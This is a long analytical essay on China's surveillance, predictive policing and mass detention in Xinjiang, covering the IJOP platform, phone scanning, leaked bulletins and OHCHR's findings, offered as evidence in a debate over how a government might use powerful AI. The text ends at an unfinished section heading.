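# Xinjiang and China's domestic surveillance as evidence of how the party-state would use powerful AI

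## The argument from Xinjiang and the background it needs

Xinjiang is a large region in the far north-west of China, home to the Uyghurs and several other mainly Muslim peoples. Since about 2016 the party-state (the Chinese Communist Party and the government it controls) has combined mass surveillance, data-driven policing and mass detention there. Many people who write about artificial intelligence (AI) treat this conduct as a forecast of how the party-state would rule with far more powerful AI. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, argued along these lines in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, and in May the company published *2028*, a policy paper that cites Xinjiang by name. Amodei and Anthropic both use the argument to conclude that China must not lead in AI. To prevent that, Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories, wants tighter American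 controls on chip exports.

The argument has five premises.

1. The record is accurate. The party-state did in Xinjiang roughly what researchers, journalists and UN officials have reported.
2. The record reflects lasting aims of the central leadership, and Xinjiang was not an exception.
3. Practical shortages limited the scale of the repression: too little labour, too little information about residents, and officials whom the leadership could not fully rely on.
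4. AI would remove those limits, and more control would follow.
5. People who held decisive AI capability, an advantage too large for anyone to resist, would act on the same aims.

Someone can accept the first premise and still reject the forecast. If the campaign was one regional boss's project, or a panicked response to a series of attacks, it is weak evidence about what Beijing would do in other places and decades. And if Beijing detained about as many people as it wanted to, extra capacity would change little. Amodei relies heavily on the idea that Beijing lacked capacity. He writes that today's autocracies need humans to carry out their orders, and that humans often have limits to how inhumane they will be. Anthropic makes the same point about human enforcers, but it also says technology in Xinjiang enabled repression "at a scale that humans alone could not achieve". These claims are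 in slight tension, since the second implies that machines had already loosened the limit.

Better tools also may not lead to more control. Police who know more about each resident might detain more people because they find more suspects, or fewer because they no longer have to detain many others to catch the person they want.

*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that it is strange to justify American weapons work by a danger that, on Amodei's own account, would fall mostly on Chinese people. This objection does not weaken the forecast for China itself, but it does count against the policy, because a government's repression of its own citizens is not in itself evidence that it intends to repress people elsewhere.

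### The region, its peoples and its rulers

Xinjiang covers 1.66 million square kilometres, about a sixth of China, and borders eight countries, according to Amnesty International's *Background on Xinjiang*. It produces oil, gas, coal and cotton, and its people have historically been among the poorest in the country. The UN human rights office (OHCHR 2022) puts the population at 25.85 million. About 45 per cent are Uyghurs, who speak a Turkic language and are mostly Sunni Muslims, and about 42 per cent are Han, China's majority people. Kazakhs, Kyrgyz, Hui, Tajiks and others make up the rest. In the 1953 census, Uyghurs were over 75 per cent of the population and Han were 7 per cent. OHCHR attributes the change largely to Han migration encouraged by government incentives.

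The Uyghurs live mainly in the oases of the south, around the Tarim Basin. The Chinese government says Xinjiang has been Chinese territory since ancient times. Timothy Grose, in *The Patient Labor of Assimilation*, argues that this claim oversimplifies an uneven and contested history, and notes that the name Xinjiang, "New Territory", dates only from the late nineteenth century.

Xinjiang is formally an autonomous region with its own government, but the government's chairman ranks below the regional party secretary, whom the central leadership in Beijing picks. The Uyghur Human Rights Project (2023), an advocacy group, explains that the party controls the police by putting its own officials into the leading posts and by running the Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission, which directs the police, the intelligence service, the courts, the prosecutors and the prisons. Xi Jinping, the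 party's general secretary, has called this apparatus the party's "knife handle".

Xinjiang has a regional commission of the same kind, and it does more than its counterparts. Elsewhere the commission typically coordinates other agencies, according to researchers at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) writing in The Strategist, the institute's commentary site, but in Xinjiang it set off millions of local investigations. It also directed the agencies in charge of the camps through a subordinate "stability maintenance" command, according to the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Policing East Turkistan*. Officials held people in the camps for political re-education without trial, and the government calls the camps "vocational education and training centres". One party body thus oversaw the police, the courts and the camps.

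"Stability maintenance" (*weiwen*) is the party's term for preventing protest, unrest and organised opposition. Scholars would class much of it as preventive repression, which aims to stop opposition from forming instead of punishing it once it appears. In Xinjiang the term covers far more than policing. *The architecture of repression* (Xu, Leibold and Impiombato 2021), an ASPI study of the region's governance, discusses propaganda, the camps, labour assignments and population control under the heading "There is no department that doesn't have something to do with stability".

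Whether the record shows the central leadership's aims depends on how much of this Beijing ordered and how much the region devised. The Xinjiang Papers, a set of internal party documents leaked in 2019, include speeches by Xi and the regional secretary, as well as Central Committee commands to every level of government down to the county. RUSI's *Peering into China's Decision-Making*, an analysis from a London defence institute, therefore treats them as detailed evidence of central direction. The role of lower-level officials is much less clear. Xu and colleagues observed that outsiders knew little about the actual perpetrators inside the system and tended to blame the party as a whole, the regional secretary or Xi.

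### From the 2009 riots to 2026

In July 2009 riots broke out in Urumqi, the regional capital. A series of attacks followed in 2013 and 2014, some in cities far from Xinjiang, including Beijing and Kunming. OHCHR writes that the violence outside the region killed scores of people and that the government has consistently called it terrorism. On 30 April 2014, as Xi was finishing a visit to Xinjiang, attackers with knives and explosives struck a railway station in Urumqi, killing one bystander and injuring 79 people. Two attackers also died.

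The next month the government launched the Strike Hard Campaign against "violent terrorism", which it tied to religious extremism and separatism. The campaign was broad, even by the government's own count. A 2019 policy paper reported that since 2014 the authorities had arrested 12,995 terrorists and punished more than twice as many people, 30,645, for illegal religious activities.

The crackdown in Xinjiang escalated sharply under a new party secretary, Chen Quanguo, who was moved there on 29 August 2016 after five years in the same post in Tibet. In Tibet he had introduced "grid style management", which divides urban neighbourhoods into small zones for policing, as The China Story's *'Round the Clock, Three Dimensional Control'* describes. Detention peaked between 2017 and 2019. The usual estimate is that about a million people were in custody at the peak, a figure that Grose calls plausible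 but unverifiable. The government says Xinjiang has had no terrorist incident since 2016, and officials present this as proof that the approach worked. By that account, detention peaked after the attacks had stopped.

The authorities closed the camps some time in 2019, on Grose's reading of the evidence, but the courts kept handing down long prison terms. On 25 December 2021 Ma Xingrui replaced Chen. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China probes Politburo member in widest purge since 1976*, credits Ma with loosening his predecessor's hard line. Human Rights Watch, in a statement of August 2026, finds the crackdown still severe, with hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in prison. Both accounts can be right, because many sentences handed down before Ma arrived would outlast his time in the post. In the sentencing data that Grose cites, the average term for convictions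 in 2017 was 9.24 years, so a prisoner given an average sentence that year would get out in 2026 at the earliest.

Chen Xiaojiang replaced Ma in July 2025, according to NPR's *China's Communist Party investigates ex-Xinjiang leader Ma Xingrui* (2026). The party expelled Ma a year later, citing corruption, according to AsiaOne's *China purges third Politburo member in deepening anti-graft drive* (2026). His expulsion is therefore poor evidence that Beijing has changed its mind about Xinjiang. A law on ethnic minorities that China passed in March 2026 suggests it has not, since experts cited by NPR say the law cements the policy of assimilation.

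### Decisive AI capability and the AI that police use today

In the fifth premise, decisive AI capability means an AI advantage so large that no domestic opponent or foreign state could effectively resist its holder. Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" controlled by one government's military, with other states about as able to defend themselves as mice would be in a war with humans. At home, such a government could have AI read every electronic message and list everyone who disagrees with it, including people who never said so, while armed drones followed each citizen. As of October 2026, no government has anything like this capability.

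The police in Xinjiang use narrower tools than powerful AI. Cameras match faces, officers collect biometric data and monitor communications, and the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a police system that pools data on residents, sends officials names to investigate. Amodei says the surveillance he fears would be on a scale "that we don't see today, even with the CCP". Language models have begun to appear at the planning stage. The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *The Uyghur Reader* relays a news report that suspected Chinese government operatives used ChatGPT to draft proposals for surveillance tools aimed at Uyghurs.

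All of these tools produce a name, a match or a document, which a person then has to act on. An official knocks on the door, an officer makes the arrest and a guard stands watch. Decisive capability would have to replace many of those people or make their obedience irrelevant.

AI could make it much cheaper to watch a population without making any government invincible. What limited the repression in Xinjiang is relevant to that case, and existing police systems can supply evidence about it. There is no precedent for a government with nobody left to fear. The party practises stability maintenance largely because it fears unrest, and the evidence from Xinjiang since 2016 comes from a period when it still did. If that fear went away, the party might repress less, or nothing might hold it back any longer.

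### The evidence and its weak points

Independent investigators have had very little access to Xinjiang. OHCHR sought entry from 2018, but it and China did not agree on a visit by the High Commissioner until March 2022. In March 2021 the office asked China for specific official data and got no formal response. Most of what outsiders know therefore comes from five kinds of evidence. Each is prone to different errors, so a finding supported by several is much stronger than a finding supported by one.

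- Leaked files include the Xinjiang Papers and an Urumqi police database that The Intercept (2021) described, with millions of text messages and call records in it. Outsiders cannot always authenticate such files, and they cannot tell what a leaker left out. China's government called the Xinjiang Papers a fabrication. OHCHR judged a number of the leaked documents highly likely to be authentic, could not verify others, and based no finding on a leaked document alone.
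- Official statistics cover prosecutions, population, spending and employment. Officials choose what to publish, and they have quotas to meet. Grose quotes the diary of a village official who went through 454 people in 2018 to see who could pass as "transferred into employment", and still fell well short of his target.
- Satellite images show where the authorities built walls and watchtowers, and when. They do not show how many people are inside. One detention centre that Grose discusses, built for 1,000 inmates, held 3,695 people on state security grounds at the height of the campaign, going by the account of an officer who served there.
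- Procurement notices, in which local governments invite bids for cameras and software, record what officials wanted to buy. Whether the equipment arrived and did its job is harder to establish. ChinaFile, an online magazine that analysed such notices from across China, listed "how well do any of these systems actually work?" among its own questions.
- Testimony comes from former detainees, their relatives and former staff, nearly all of them now abroad, and those who got out may not be typical. OHCHR interviewed 40 people, 26 of whom said they had been detainees or had worked in the facilities. Sixteen of the 40 were Kazakhs, although all the groups other than Uyghurs and Han together make up only about 13 per cent of the region's population.

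## How residents of Xinjiang were watched and flagged to the police

Surveillance is one of the better documented parts of the campaign in Xinjiang. Outsiders have obtained a police app, a police database and several confidential bulletins, and can check each against the others. Nearly all of this material dates from 2016 to 2019, but Human Rights Watch found in August 2026 that mass surveillance was continuing.

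### What officials collected

In 2018, Uyghurs had to pass a metal detector and a facial-recognition camera to enter the main bazaar in Urumqi. At checkpoints across the city, police ran identity cards and faces through a computer. If the screen showed yellow, orange or red, they questioned the person and sometimes arrested them. According to The Intercept, the leaked Urumqi database holds records of more than two million checkpoint stops over two years in and around the city, which has 3.5 million people. Officers worked from a list of nearly three dozen categories of people to stop, and they often stopped the relatives of detainees.

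The checks fell unequally on residents. ChinaFile's *'Because There Were Cameras, I Didn't Ask Any Questions'* (2020) describes how Vera Zhou, a student at the University of Washington, set off an alarm when she scanned her card and face at a mall in the summer of 2019. When she was outside her home police precinct, she usually pretended to have forgotten her card and acted like a wealthy Han student too busy for mall security. This could have worked only if guards let confident Han shoppers through without a scan.

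Some checkpoints collected data without people's knowledge. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) identified machines called "data doors", which read the identifying numbers of phones carried through them. Other sensors collected the addresses of nearby phones and computers over wifi. The police could use this data to follow a device, and so its owner, from place to place.

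Chen Quanguo brought the street-corner "convenience police stations" to Xinjiang from Tibet. They offered wifi and phone charging, and police also used them to search phones and scan faces. Qidaowan, a precinct of about 30,000 people in Urumqi, had 40 of them. In one week of April 2018, officers there plugged 2,057 people's phones into a device they called the "anti-terrorism sword", according to a police report that The Intercept published. The device copies contacts and messages and checks stored files against a list of banned ones. The officers also ran facial recognition on 935 people, and they recorded no suspects.

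Police files from the same city contain complaints from residents whom officers had searched three times in one night. Some people went back to old phones to avoid the trouble. Over periods of just under two years, the authorities gathered close to 11 million text messages, 11.8 million records of phone calls and seven million contacts.

Human Rights Watch reported that the authorities also collected DNA, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types from all residents aged 12 to 65, and voice samples from anyone who applied for a passport. Much of this took place under the "Physicals for All" programme, which the government has always presented as a public health measure. The Urumqi files contradict that, showing that staff at the convenience police stations routinely carried out the programme and that officials reported people who did not take part to the police. One plan called for officers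 to use the IJOP for "physical checkup" work on students returning to a college, and to tell the national security team at once if the check turned up any suspicious label.

The authorities also tracked residents through their cars. From July 2016, petrol stations had to read each car's number plate and make the driver swipe an identity card before filling up. Second-hand car dealers had to install card readers and cameras too, and the data went to the traffic police.

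Much of the rest of the information came from questionnaires. Officials visited homes and typed residents' answers into a form on their phones, which had spaces for height, blood type, religious and political status, bank account and relatives. Former residents remember being asked whether they owned exercise equipment. Neighbours also sent in tips, and police in one Urumqi district publicly told people to stop submitting "filler", such as reports of children urinating in a lift.

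This equipment may not all have worked. A security researcher found a database of 2.6 million people in Xinjiang unprotected on the internet, with identity numbers and locations in it. The EFF, an American digital-rights group, argued that the leak proved the tracking was real but also gave reason to doubt the competence of the people running it. It noted that Chinese surveillance projects are often partly "security theater", meant to intimidate people by being seen.

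### Nearly 11 million phone searches

The phone searches are the only part of the system where outsiders can see both what police looked for and what they found. Human Rights Watch (2023) analysed a list in the leaked Urumqi database of about 50,000 photo, audio and video files that police classed as "violent and terrorist", along with a record of searches for those files. Urumqi police had forced residents to install an app called Jingwang Weishi, which searched their phones without their noticing.

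For each file on a phone, the app computed an MD5 hash, a short code that is the same for every exact copy of a file and almost always different for any other file. It then checked the code against the police list and reported any match. This method uses little computing power and reliably finds copies of a known video, but it cannot assess a video that nobody has listed yet. It involves no AI.

Human Rights Watch had good grounds for treating the list as genuine. The Open Technology Fund, an American internet-freedom organisation, had already analysed Jingwang Weishi, and the format of the leaked results matched the output it had described. The New York Times had also extracted a list of 73,314 codes from a different app, which police put on travellers' phones at the border. That list included all but 29 of the Urumqi codes.

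Over nine months in 2017 and 2018, the app made nearly 11 million searches of 1.2 million phones. It found banned files on about 1,400 of the phones.

The results depend on whether one counts files or phones. Of the roughly 1,000 different files that matched, 57 per cent were common religious material, including readings of every chapter of the Quran. About 9 per cent had violent content, 4 per cent called for violence, and Human Rights Watch could not identify 28 per cent. The count by phone is more favourable to the police. Nearly 42 per cent of the 1,400 phones held violent or gruesome material, including Islamic State footage and material from Mexican drug cartels, and only 12 per cent held common religious files. Files that called for violence were on 4 per cent of the phones.

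That last figure is about 56 of 1.2 million phones, or roughly one in 21,000. It may be too low, because people with something to hide could have switched phones, and Human Rights Watch could not classify the files on nearly half of the flagged phones. But having a recording that calls for jihad is very different from planning an attack. The full police list also included a documentary about the Tiananmen Square massacre and two episodes of a popular Chinese travel show set in Syria.

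A match could lead to prison. One Uyghur told Human Rights Watch about a 60-year-old cellmate who had sent his daughter an audio recording of a religious teaching, which she passed on to a friend. The father received six years in prison and the daughter three.

### From an odd electricity bill to a police inquiry

The phone searches were one source of data for a larger system, the IJOP. In March 2016 CETC, a state-owned military contractor, announced that it had won a contract to build a programme that would predict terrorism by collecting information about everyday behaviour and flagging unusual activity. Beijing still cites terrorism to justify such systems, and officials say they keep Xinjiang safe by targeting criminals "with precision".

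Most of what is known about how the IJOP works comes from the phone app that officials used to communicate with it. The first version came out in December 2016, and for a time anyone could download it, according to BuzzFeed News' *Here's How China Uses An App To Repress Muslims*. In early 2018, Human Rights Watch obtained a version from November 2017 and hired Cure53, a security company in Berlin, to reverse engineer it.

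The researchers who examined the app had no username or password and did not connect to the IJOP's servers. By rebuilding many of the app's screens and reading the code behind others, they could see what officials had to ask, which answers the app offered and what kinds of alert it could display. They could not see the data about real people or the server program that selected which names to send. An app can also contain code that is not in use. BuzzFeed News reported that the app matched faces with software from Face++, a Chinese facial-recognition company, but Human Rights Watch confirmed that the company's code in the app did not work.

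The central system appears to have collected data from cameras, checkpoints, wifi sensors, petrol stations, electricity meters, parcel deliveries and officials who visited people's homes. It attached each record to the person's national identity number, so that a car, a phone and a meter reading could all be linked to the same person.

It then looked for anything unusual. Much of this seems to have relied on simple rules, such as prompting an investigation if the person buying petrol was not the car's registered owner. Other triggers included higher electricity use than normal, a phone that dropped off the network, a stay abroad that officials considered too long, and a move away from the place of registration without police permission. The app could also send an officer to question someone because a relative had a new phone number.

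The central system then sent what the app called an "investigative mission" to an official's phone, with the person's name, address, identity number and the reason for the alert. If the person had just passed a checkpoint, the app could instruct the officer to collect information, hold the person for interrogation or arrest them immediately.

In most other cases the official visited the person and filled in a form. For unusual electricity use, the app offered a menu of explanations, including new appliances, renovation work, being a farmer, and having tools with no reasonable domestic use. The official might also have to check the person's phone for any of 51 suspect internet tools, including WhatsApp and virtual private networks, which hide a user's browsing. The official then recorded whether the person seemed suspicious and whether the police should look further, and sent the answers back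 to the IJOP, giving it more data for later searches.

The menus also show what the platform could not find out by itself. The listed explanations for an unused identity card included that its owner had left Xinjiang or was in "political education". Human Rights Watch inferred from an option like the first that the IJOP probably had no link to police systems in other provinces. By the same reasoning, the platform may not have had a reliable record of who was in Xinjiang's own camps.

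Officials used the app to explain alerts and to sort people, choosing from a menu of 36 problematic "person types". Behaviour treated as suspicious included donating to mosques, preaching the Quran without permission, "not socializing with neighbors" and often avoiding the front door. Officials were also told to watch for followers of Wahhabism, a strict form of Islam, and for the families of suicide bombers. Most of these items have no obvious connection with terrorism, and Human Rights Watch concluded that gathering information against real violence was not a central goal of the system.

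In one case from the Urumqi files, described by The Intercept, the IJOP sent local police a report that a woman related to a supposed extremist had been offered free travel through a group on the messaging app WeChat. The group had more than 200 members from ethnic minorities, many of them relatives of prisoners, and police were ordered to investigate immediately. They rounded up one man, who had never heard of the group. Police wrote that he "has good behavior and we do not have any suspicion". They still confiscated his phone and assigned an official to visit and watch his household, apparently because his eldest sister had invited a couple to an online religious discussion group five months earlier. The couple she invited were sent to a camp.

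Human Rights Watch (2020) found that police and other officials alone decided whom to send to the camps, after considering the IJOP's alert along with the person's "general performance" and other information. China's constitution requires prosecutors or courts to approve every arrest, but they seem to have had no part in these decisions.

### One week in June 2017

The China Cables, a set of confidential documents that journalists published in November 2019, include four bulletins about the IJOP. The most informative is number 14 of the *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin* (2017), issued by the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command, the party's headquarters for the crackdown. In a handwritten note, Zhu Hailun, who then led the region's political and legal affairs commission, told officials in the south to check more intensively.

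Between 19 and 25 June 2017, the platform sent officials in southern Xinjiang the names of 24,412 people flagged as suspicious. By the end of that week, officials had put 15,683 of them in "education and training", meaning the camps, criminally detained 706, and placed 2,096 under preventive surveillance. They were "temporarily unable" to detain another 5,508, and no outcome is given for the remaining 419.

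Within seven days, officials sent about 64 per cent of the people on the list to a camp. They sent 22 people to a camp for each one they detained on a criminal charge. If the authorities had believed these people were planning attacks, there would probably have been many more criminal cases.

The bulletin also gives figures for each prefecture, which vary widely. The percentages below are calculated from these figures. In the English translation, the prefecture totals add up to 24,612, which is 200 more than the stated total, so at least one figure is wrong.

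| Prefecture | Names sent | To the camps | Share to the camps | Criminally detained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kashgar | 16,354 | 11,165 | 68% | none listed |
| Hotan | 3,282 | 2,475 | 75% | 542 |
| Kizilsu | 2,596 | 737 | 28% | 85 |
| Aksu | 2,380 | 1,306 | 55% | 79 |

All four prefectures received their names from the same platform in the same week. Officials in Hotan sent three quarters of the people on their list to camps, compared with little more than a quarter in Kizilsu. The platform may have picked out more serious cases in Hotan, but it is at least as likely that local officials decided much of the outcome by how hard they looked for people and how willing they were to let them go.

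In its instructions, the Command pushed officials towards detention. Officials had trouble checking people who had moved away, phones registered in other people's names, and dead people whose papers somebody was still using. They also found public employees and university students "difficult to handle". The Command called people who were hard to check "risks within risks" and ordered a more thorough search for them. Even a public employee with nothing against him had to write a guarantee. The Command told officials to choose a measure based on a person's tags, each of which had a weight, and to treat people more harshly if they had several tags or had associates with tags.

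Another bulletin, from 29 June, shows how the platform could narrow down a very large group. The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command had searched for users of Zapya, an app for sharing files directly between phones, and counted 1,869,310 Uyghurs who had used it in the past year. It then compared them with its lists of unauthorised imams, fugitives, criminal detainees, people who had gone abroad and others, which left 40,557 names. Local officials had three days to check each person. They were to gather evidence against anyone suspected of terrorism and send anyone they could not clear for the moment to "concentrated training".

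The other two bulletins apply the same method to smaller groups. One identifies 4,122 people who had used the same identity card to open and close an account, apparently for a phone, at least three times in less than two years. The other, from the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command, covers people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality or obtained papers at Chinese embassies. Anyone abroad for whom officials could not rule out terrorism was to be arrested on crossing the border. Amnesty International's *Leaked Chinese government documents* describes this approach as a way of choosing "entire categories of Xinjiang residents for detention". That seems right, because the bulletins first select a category of people and only then have officials investigate each individual.

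### The reasons on the Aksu list

A leaked spreadsheet from Aksu prefecture, titled "List of IJOP Trainees", names more than 2,000 people whom officials sent to a camp between mid-2016 and late 2018. About half were women. For each person it gives the date and reason for detention, and the batch in which the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) had flagged them.

Human Rights Watch received the list from Radio Free Asia's Uyghur service and checked its authenticity. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 people on it as close relatives. Two of nearly 200 identity numbers appeared on a public court blacklist, and 14 of 27 Chinese phone numbers led to WeChat accounts, most of which seemed to belong to Uyghurs from Aksu. The same source had supplied recordings whose coordinates placed them inside a building complex already identified as a camp. These checks don't verify every entry, but faking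 the list would have taken a very elaborate effort.

Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason in only about one case in ten. Even in those cases, they did not claim that the person had committed, planned or supported any violence. About a fifth of this group had downloaded or shared banned material, and most of the others were related to somebody who had. So roughly 2 per cent of the people on the list were in a camp because of material on their own phones.

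The remaining reasons include many ordinary activities. People were held in the camp for reciting the Quran, having too many children, travelling to Turkey or to Beijing, repeatedly switching off their phones, or using Skype. One man was held for not paying rent on his land, and another for studying the Quran in the mid-1980s and letting his wife wear a veil in the early 2000s. Some entries describe the person only as generally untrustworthy or as belonging to a generation that officials did not trust.

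A woman Human Rights Watch calls Ms. T was detained for "links to sensitive countries". Officials had recorded four calls from a foreign number in March 2017, with the length of each to the second. Human Rights Watch called the number and reached Ms. T's sister.

The reasons officials recorded on a list like this are not always why they detained somebody. An official who had worked with the IJOP told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that at first he and his colleagues arrested people who spread terrorist videos or sent money to a militant group. Then every locality got a quota for arrests. "We began to arrest people randomly," he said, and he described taking in drunkards, people who argued with their neighbours and people who were lazy, and accusing them all of extremism. If that was common, officials may have detained some of the people on the Aksu list to fill a quota and found the reasons afterwards.

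The same official said that his colleagues later became lax. They had too many inquiries to do properly, so they asked leading questions. If the platform had lost track of a villager, they asked whether he had been working in his fields, and when he said yes they wrote that everything was fine. This is one person's account, and he did not say how typical his area was. If it is accurate, an alert from the same system could send a harmless person to a camp in 2017 and be barely investigated in 2018.

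### How much of this was prediction

The IJOP fits the usual definition of predictive policing, because the authorities used data to flag people before knowing of any offence. It is unclear whether the system could predict anything. None of the leaked material includes a test of how often the people it flagged turned out to be dangerous, and Human Rights Watch could not tell how much statistical analysis, if any, the server used.

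The surveillance methods that can be seen are mostly simple. The app ran on "if this, then that" rules, the phone searches compared codes, and the bulletins compared one list with another. The Associated Press, in an investigation carried by Fortune (2025), found that administrators in Xinjiang ranked residents as high, medium or low risk, often on a 100-point scale, and took points off for growing a beard, being aged between 15 and 55, or simply being Uyghur. This scoring could have been done on paper. Because Uyghurs lost points for their ethnicity, more of them would be flagged as suspects whatever they did. The agency drew partly on emails and a database from Landasoft, the company behind the Urumqi police software. The Independent, which also carried the investigation, describes how reporters tested phone numbers and compared the files with public records.

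The police did use AI to recognise faces and number plates. A police phone screen published by The Intercept shows five possible matches for one face, the best rated 95.58 per cent likely to be correct, with an instruction to arrest the man if he was the person in the record. Darren Byler, an anthropologist who studies Xinjiang, thought the Urumqi files showed growing use of machine learning, citing 935 face scans in one week in Qidaowan and rising numbers of IJOP alerts in 2018 and 2019. The face scans are good evidence for his view, but the alerts are weaker evidence because the same simple rules would produce more of them as more data came in.

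Recognising a face is much easier than identifying someone who will carry out an attack. Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, made a similar point about China's older surveillance in general. He told the Financial Times, in remarks relayed by Antena 3's *Algoritmul care te vede înainte să te miști*, that it reacts to events and is poor at working out the intentions of people the police are not already watching.

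Better software would help, but attackers are so rare that even an excellent test would mostly flag harmless people. Suppose that 1,000 of a region's 10 million people, or 1 in 10,000, are dangerous, and that the police have a test that flags 99 per cent of dangerous people and clears 99 per cent of harmless ones.

The test will find 990 of the 1,000 dangerous people. It will also flag 1 per cent of the 9,999,000 harmless people, which is 99,990. The police will have about 101,000 names, and fewer than one in a hundred will be dangerous. Even a test that is 99.9 per cent accurate would flag about ten harmless people for each dangerous one. These figures are illustrative, because nobody outside the Chinese government knows the real ones. But 99 per cent is a generous assumption, because there are so few past attackers to learn from.

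A second check can clear most of the harmless people flagged by the first. If officers investigated all 101,000 people with a check that was also 99 per cent accurate and made its mistakes independently of the first, they would end up with about 980 dangerous people and 1,000 harmless ones. In principle, the home visits were this second check. But under the June 2017 instructions, officials were to send people to the camps if they could not rule out suspicion, which came close to skipping the second check, and quotas made the problem worse.

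The authorities could reply that they were never looking only for future attackers. They said they were fighting extremism, which they defined very broadly. A broader definition makes the same 99 per cent test look much more accurate, although the software is no better. If one person in ten counts as a danger, the test flags 990,000 people correctly and 90,000 by mistake, so about 92 per cent of the people it flags are flagged correctly. With a wide enough definition, officials can claim to have targeted Ms. T "with precision", even though all she did was answer a phone call from her sister.

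## Detention in camps and prisons, and how many people were held

When the IJOP sent officials a name, that person could end up in a camp or a prison. Officials held people in the camps without charge or trial, typically for two to 18 months. Courts sentenced people to prison after a prosecution, and from 2017 most sentences were five years or more. Published estimates of the number of people detained in Xinjiang often mix the two groups, which partly explains why they differ.

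People also moved between camps and prisons. Police held many suspects in pre-trial detention centres while they gathered "evidence", Grose writes, and then released them, sent them to a camp or passed them on to the courts. The Xinjiang Victims Database, a civil society project that records detainees by name, reports in *Life after prison?* (2026) 50 people whom officials sent to a camp at or soon after the end of a prison sentence. One of them, Rustem Dadihan, finished his sentence in Urumqi on 28 February 2019, and police drove him from the detention centre to a camp for "transformation through education". Other people came home from a camp, and then police arrested them again and courts sent them to prison.

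### From the police station to release

In an August 2019 policy paper, the government said the camps took three kinds of people: convicts who had served a sentence for terrorism or extremism but still seemed dangerous, people whose part in extremism was too minor to be a crime, and offenders whom prosecutors had excused because they repented. The government wrote that the training did not restrict anyone's freedom, and it told a UN committee that the centres were "schools by nature". OHCHR disputed this by citing the same policy paper, which describes the centres as residential and admission as a decision for the police or a court.

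Officials began sending people to the camps in large numbers in April 2017. Xinjiang's regional rules did not authorise the camps until October 2018, so for about 18 months officials detained people with no apparent legal basis.

None of the former detainees whom OHCHR interviewed had seen a lawyer or been told how long they would be held. Most of those detained between 2017 and 2019 had first spent time in a police station. Some learned that they were on a list, or that officials had a quota to fill. Others were detained because they had travelled abroad or downloaded WhatsApp. The Karakax list, a leaked spreadsheet from one county that OHCHR judged highly likely to be authentic, probably dates from 2019. It gives similar reasons for detaining 311 people, including wearing a veil or a beard, having too many children, being born in certain years, and applying for a passport without then leaving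 the country. These reasons match those in the Aksu list, which comes from a different place.

The China Cables, which also contain the IJOP bulletins, include an operating manual for the camps that the party's regional Political and Legal Affairs Commission issued to officials. According to TRT World's *Secret documents reveal how China mass detention camps for Uighurs work*, the commission required watch towers, double-locked doors and video surveillance throughout "to prevent escapes". Staff had to score detainees on how well they spoke Mandarin, how much ideology they had memorised and how strictly they followed rules on everything down to bathing and using the toilet. The commission also told staff to keep the camps secret and barred police from taking guns into detainees' living areas. The Chinese embassy in London called the documents "fabrication and fake news". The journalists who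 published them had consulted experts, compared signatures and checked the contents against other sources.

A manual is evidence of what the party wanted, but staff may have ignored parts of it. The Xinjiang Police Files, which researchers and news outlets published in May 2022, come closer to showing what happened in practice. They include photographs from inside the facilities of shackled and hooded detainees near armed police. They also include police protocols that required officers to interrogate every new arrival and to use handcuffs, shackles and hoods when moving people. One protocol reportedly allowed officers to shoot to kill if somebody tried to escape. This is very hard to reconcile with the government's claim that trainees were "free to join or quit programs at any time".

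Former detainees told OHCHR that they had to memorise party texts, criticise themselves and sing patriotic songs for hours. Some said staff forbade them to speak Uyghur or Kazakh. The lights stayed on all night, and detainees took two-hour shifts watching their cellmates to make sure that nobody prayed. Almost all described regular pills or injections that made them drowsy. Many also described constant hunger.

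Two thirds of the 26 former detainees described treatment that OHCHR classed as torture or other ill-treatment, such as being beaten with electric batons while strapped into a metal "tiger chair". Some of this happened in police stations before the detainees reached a camp. Some interviewees, mainly women, also reported sexual violence, including rape. OHCHR found these accounts credible but could not tell how widespread such abuse was.

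No published rule told detainees what they had to do to get out. In a speech in May 2017, Chen Quanguo made release depend largely on how far a person had been "transformed". Several interviewees said that shortly before they left, officials gave them a list of 72 or 75 crimes, asked them to choose the ones they had committed, and announced a prison sentence. The officials then let them go, but could revoke the release later. OHCHR saw this as an attempt, starting around October 2018, to give earlier detentions a legal basis. Some people also had to sign a promise of silence. One said that otherwise "there would be punishment for the whole family".

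### What OHCHR concluded and how Beijing replied

OHCHR published its assessment on 31 August 2022. China had urged the UN not to release it, according to ICIJ's *UN reports China may have committed ‘crimes against humanity’ in Xinjiang camps*.

OHCHR relied first on China's own laws, statistics and official statements, and compared them with satellite images, leaked documents and its 40 interviews. More than a third of the interviewees had either never spoken to another investigator or had chosen not to make their story public, which reduces the risk that witnesses were repeating press reports. For torture and sexual violence, OHCHR relied mainly on first-hand accounts it had collected itself. It also sent the text to the Chinese government for factual comments before publication.

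OHCHR's legal conclusion is narrower than many summaries suggest. The office wrote that the extent of arbitrary and discriminatory detention of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in 2017 to 2019, and "potentially thereafter", "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity". It made no finding of genocide, but it stated without qualification that China had committed serious human rights violations. Human Rights Watch's *China decade of impunity for crimes against Uyghurs* (2026) goes further and says that the repression amounts to crimes against humanity. Readers who prefer OHCHR's more cautious legal wording can still accept the full factual account.

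Beijing replied that the assessment went beyond the office's mandate, "distorts China's laws and policies" and "wantonly smears and slanders China" (quoted in the export-control journal WorldECR, 2022). The complaint about the mandate has no bearing on whether the facts are right. China could have answered the factual findings with the data that OHCHR had requested in 2021. Instead it told a UN committee that it could not give the number of trainees because the figure "is dynamic, as people are continuously coming and going". Prisons and schools can count the people inside on a given day even though their numbers also change.

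In December 2019 Shohrat Zakir, the chairman of the regional government, announced that all the trainees had "graduated". OHCHR could not verify this and noted that the laws behind the camps were still in force.

### Where the figure of one million comes from

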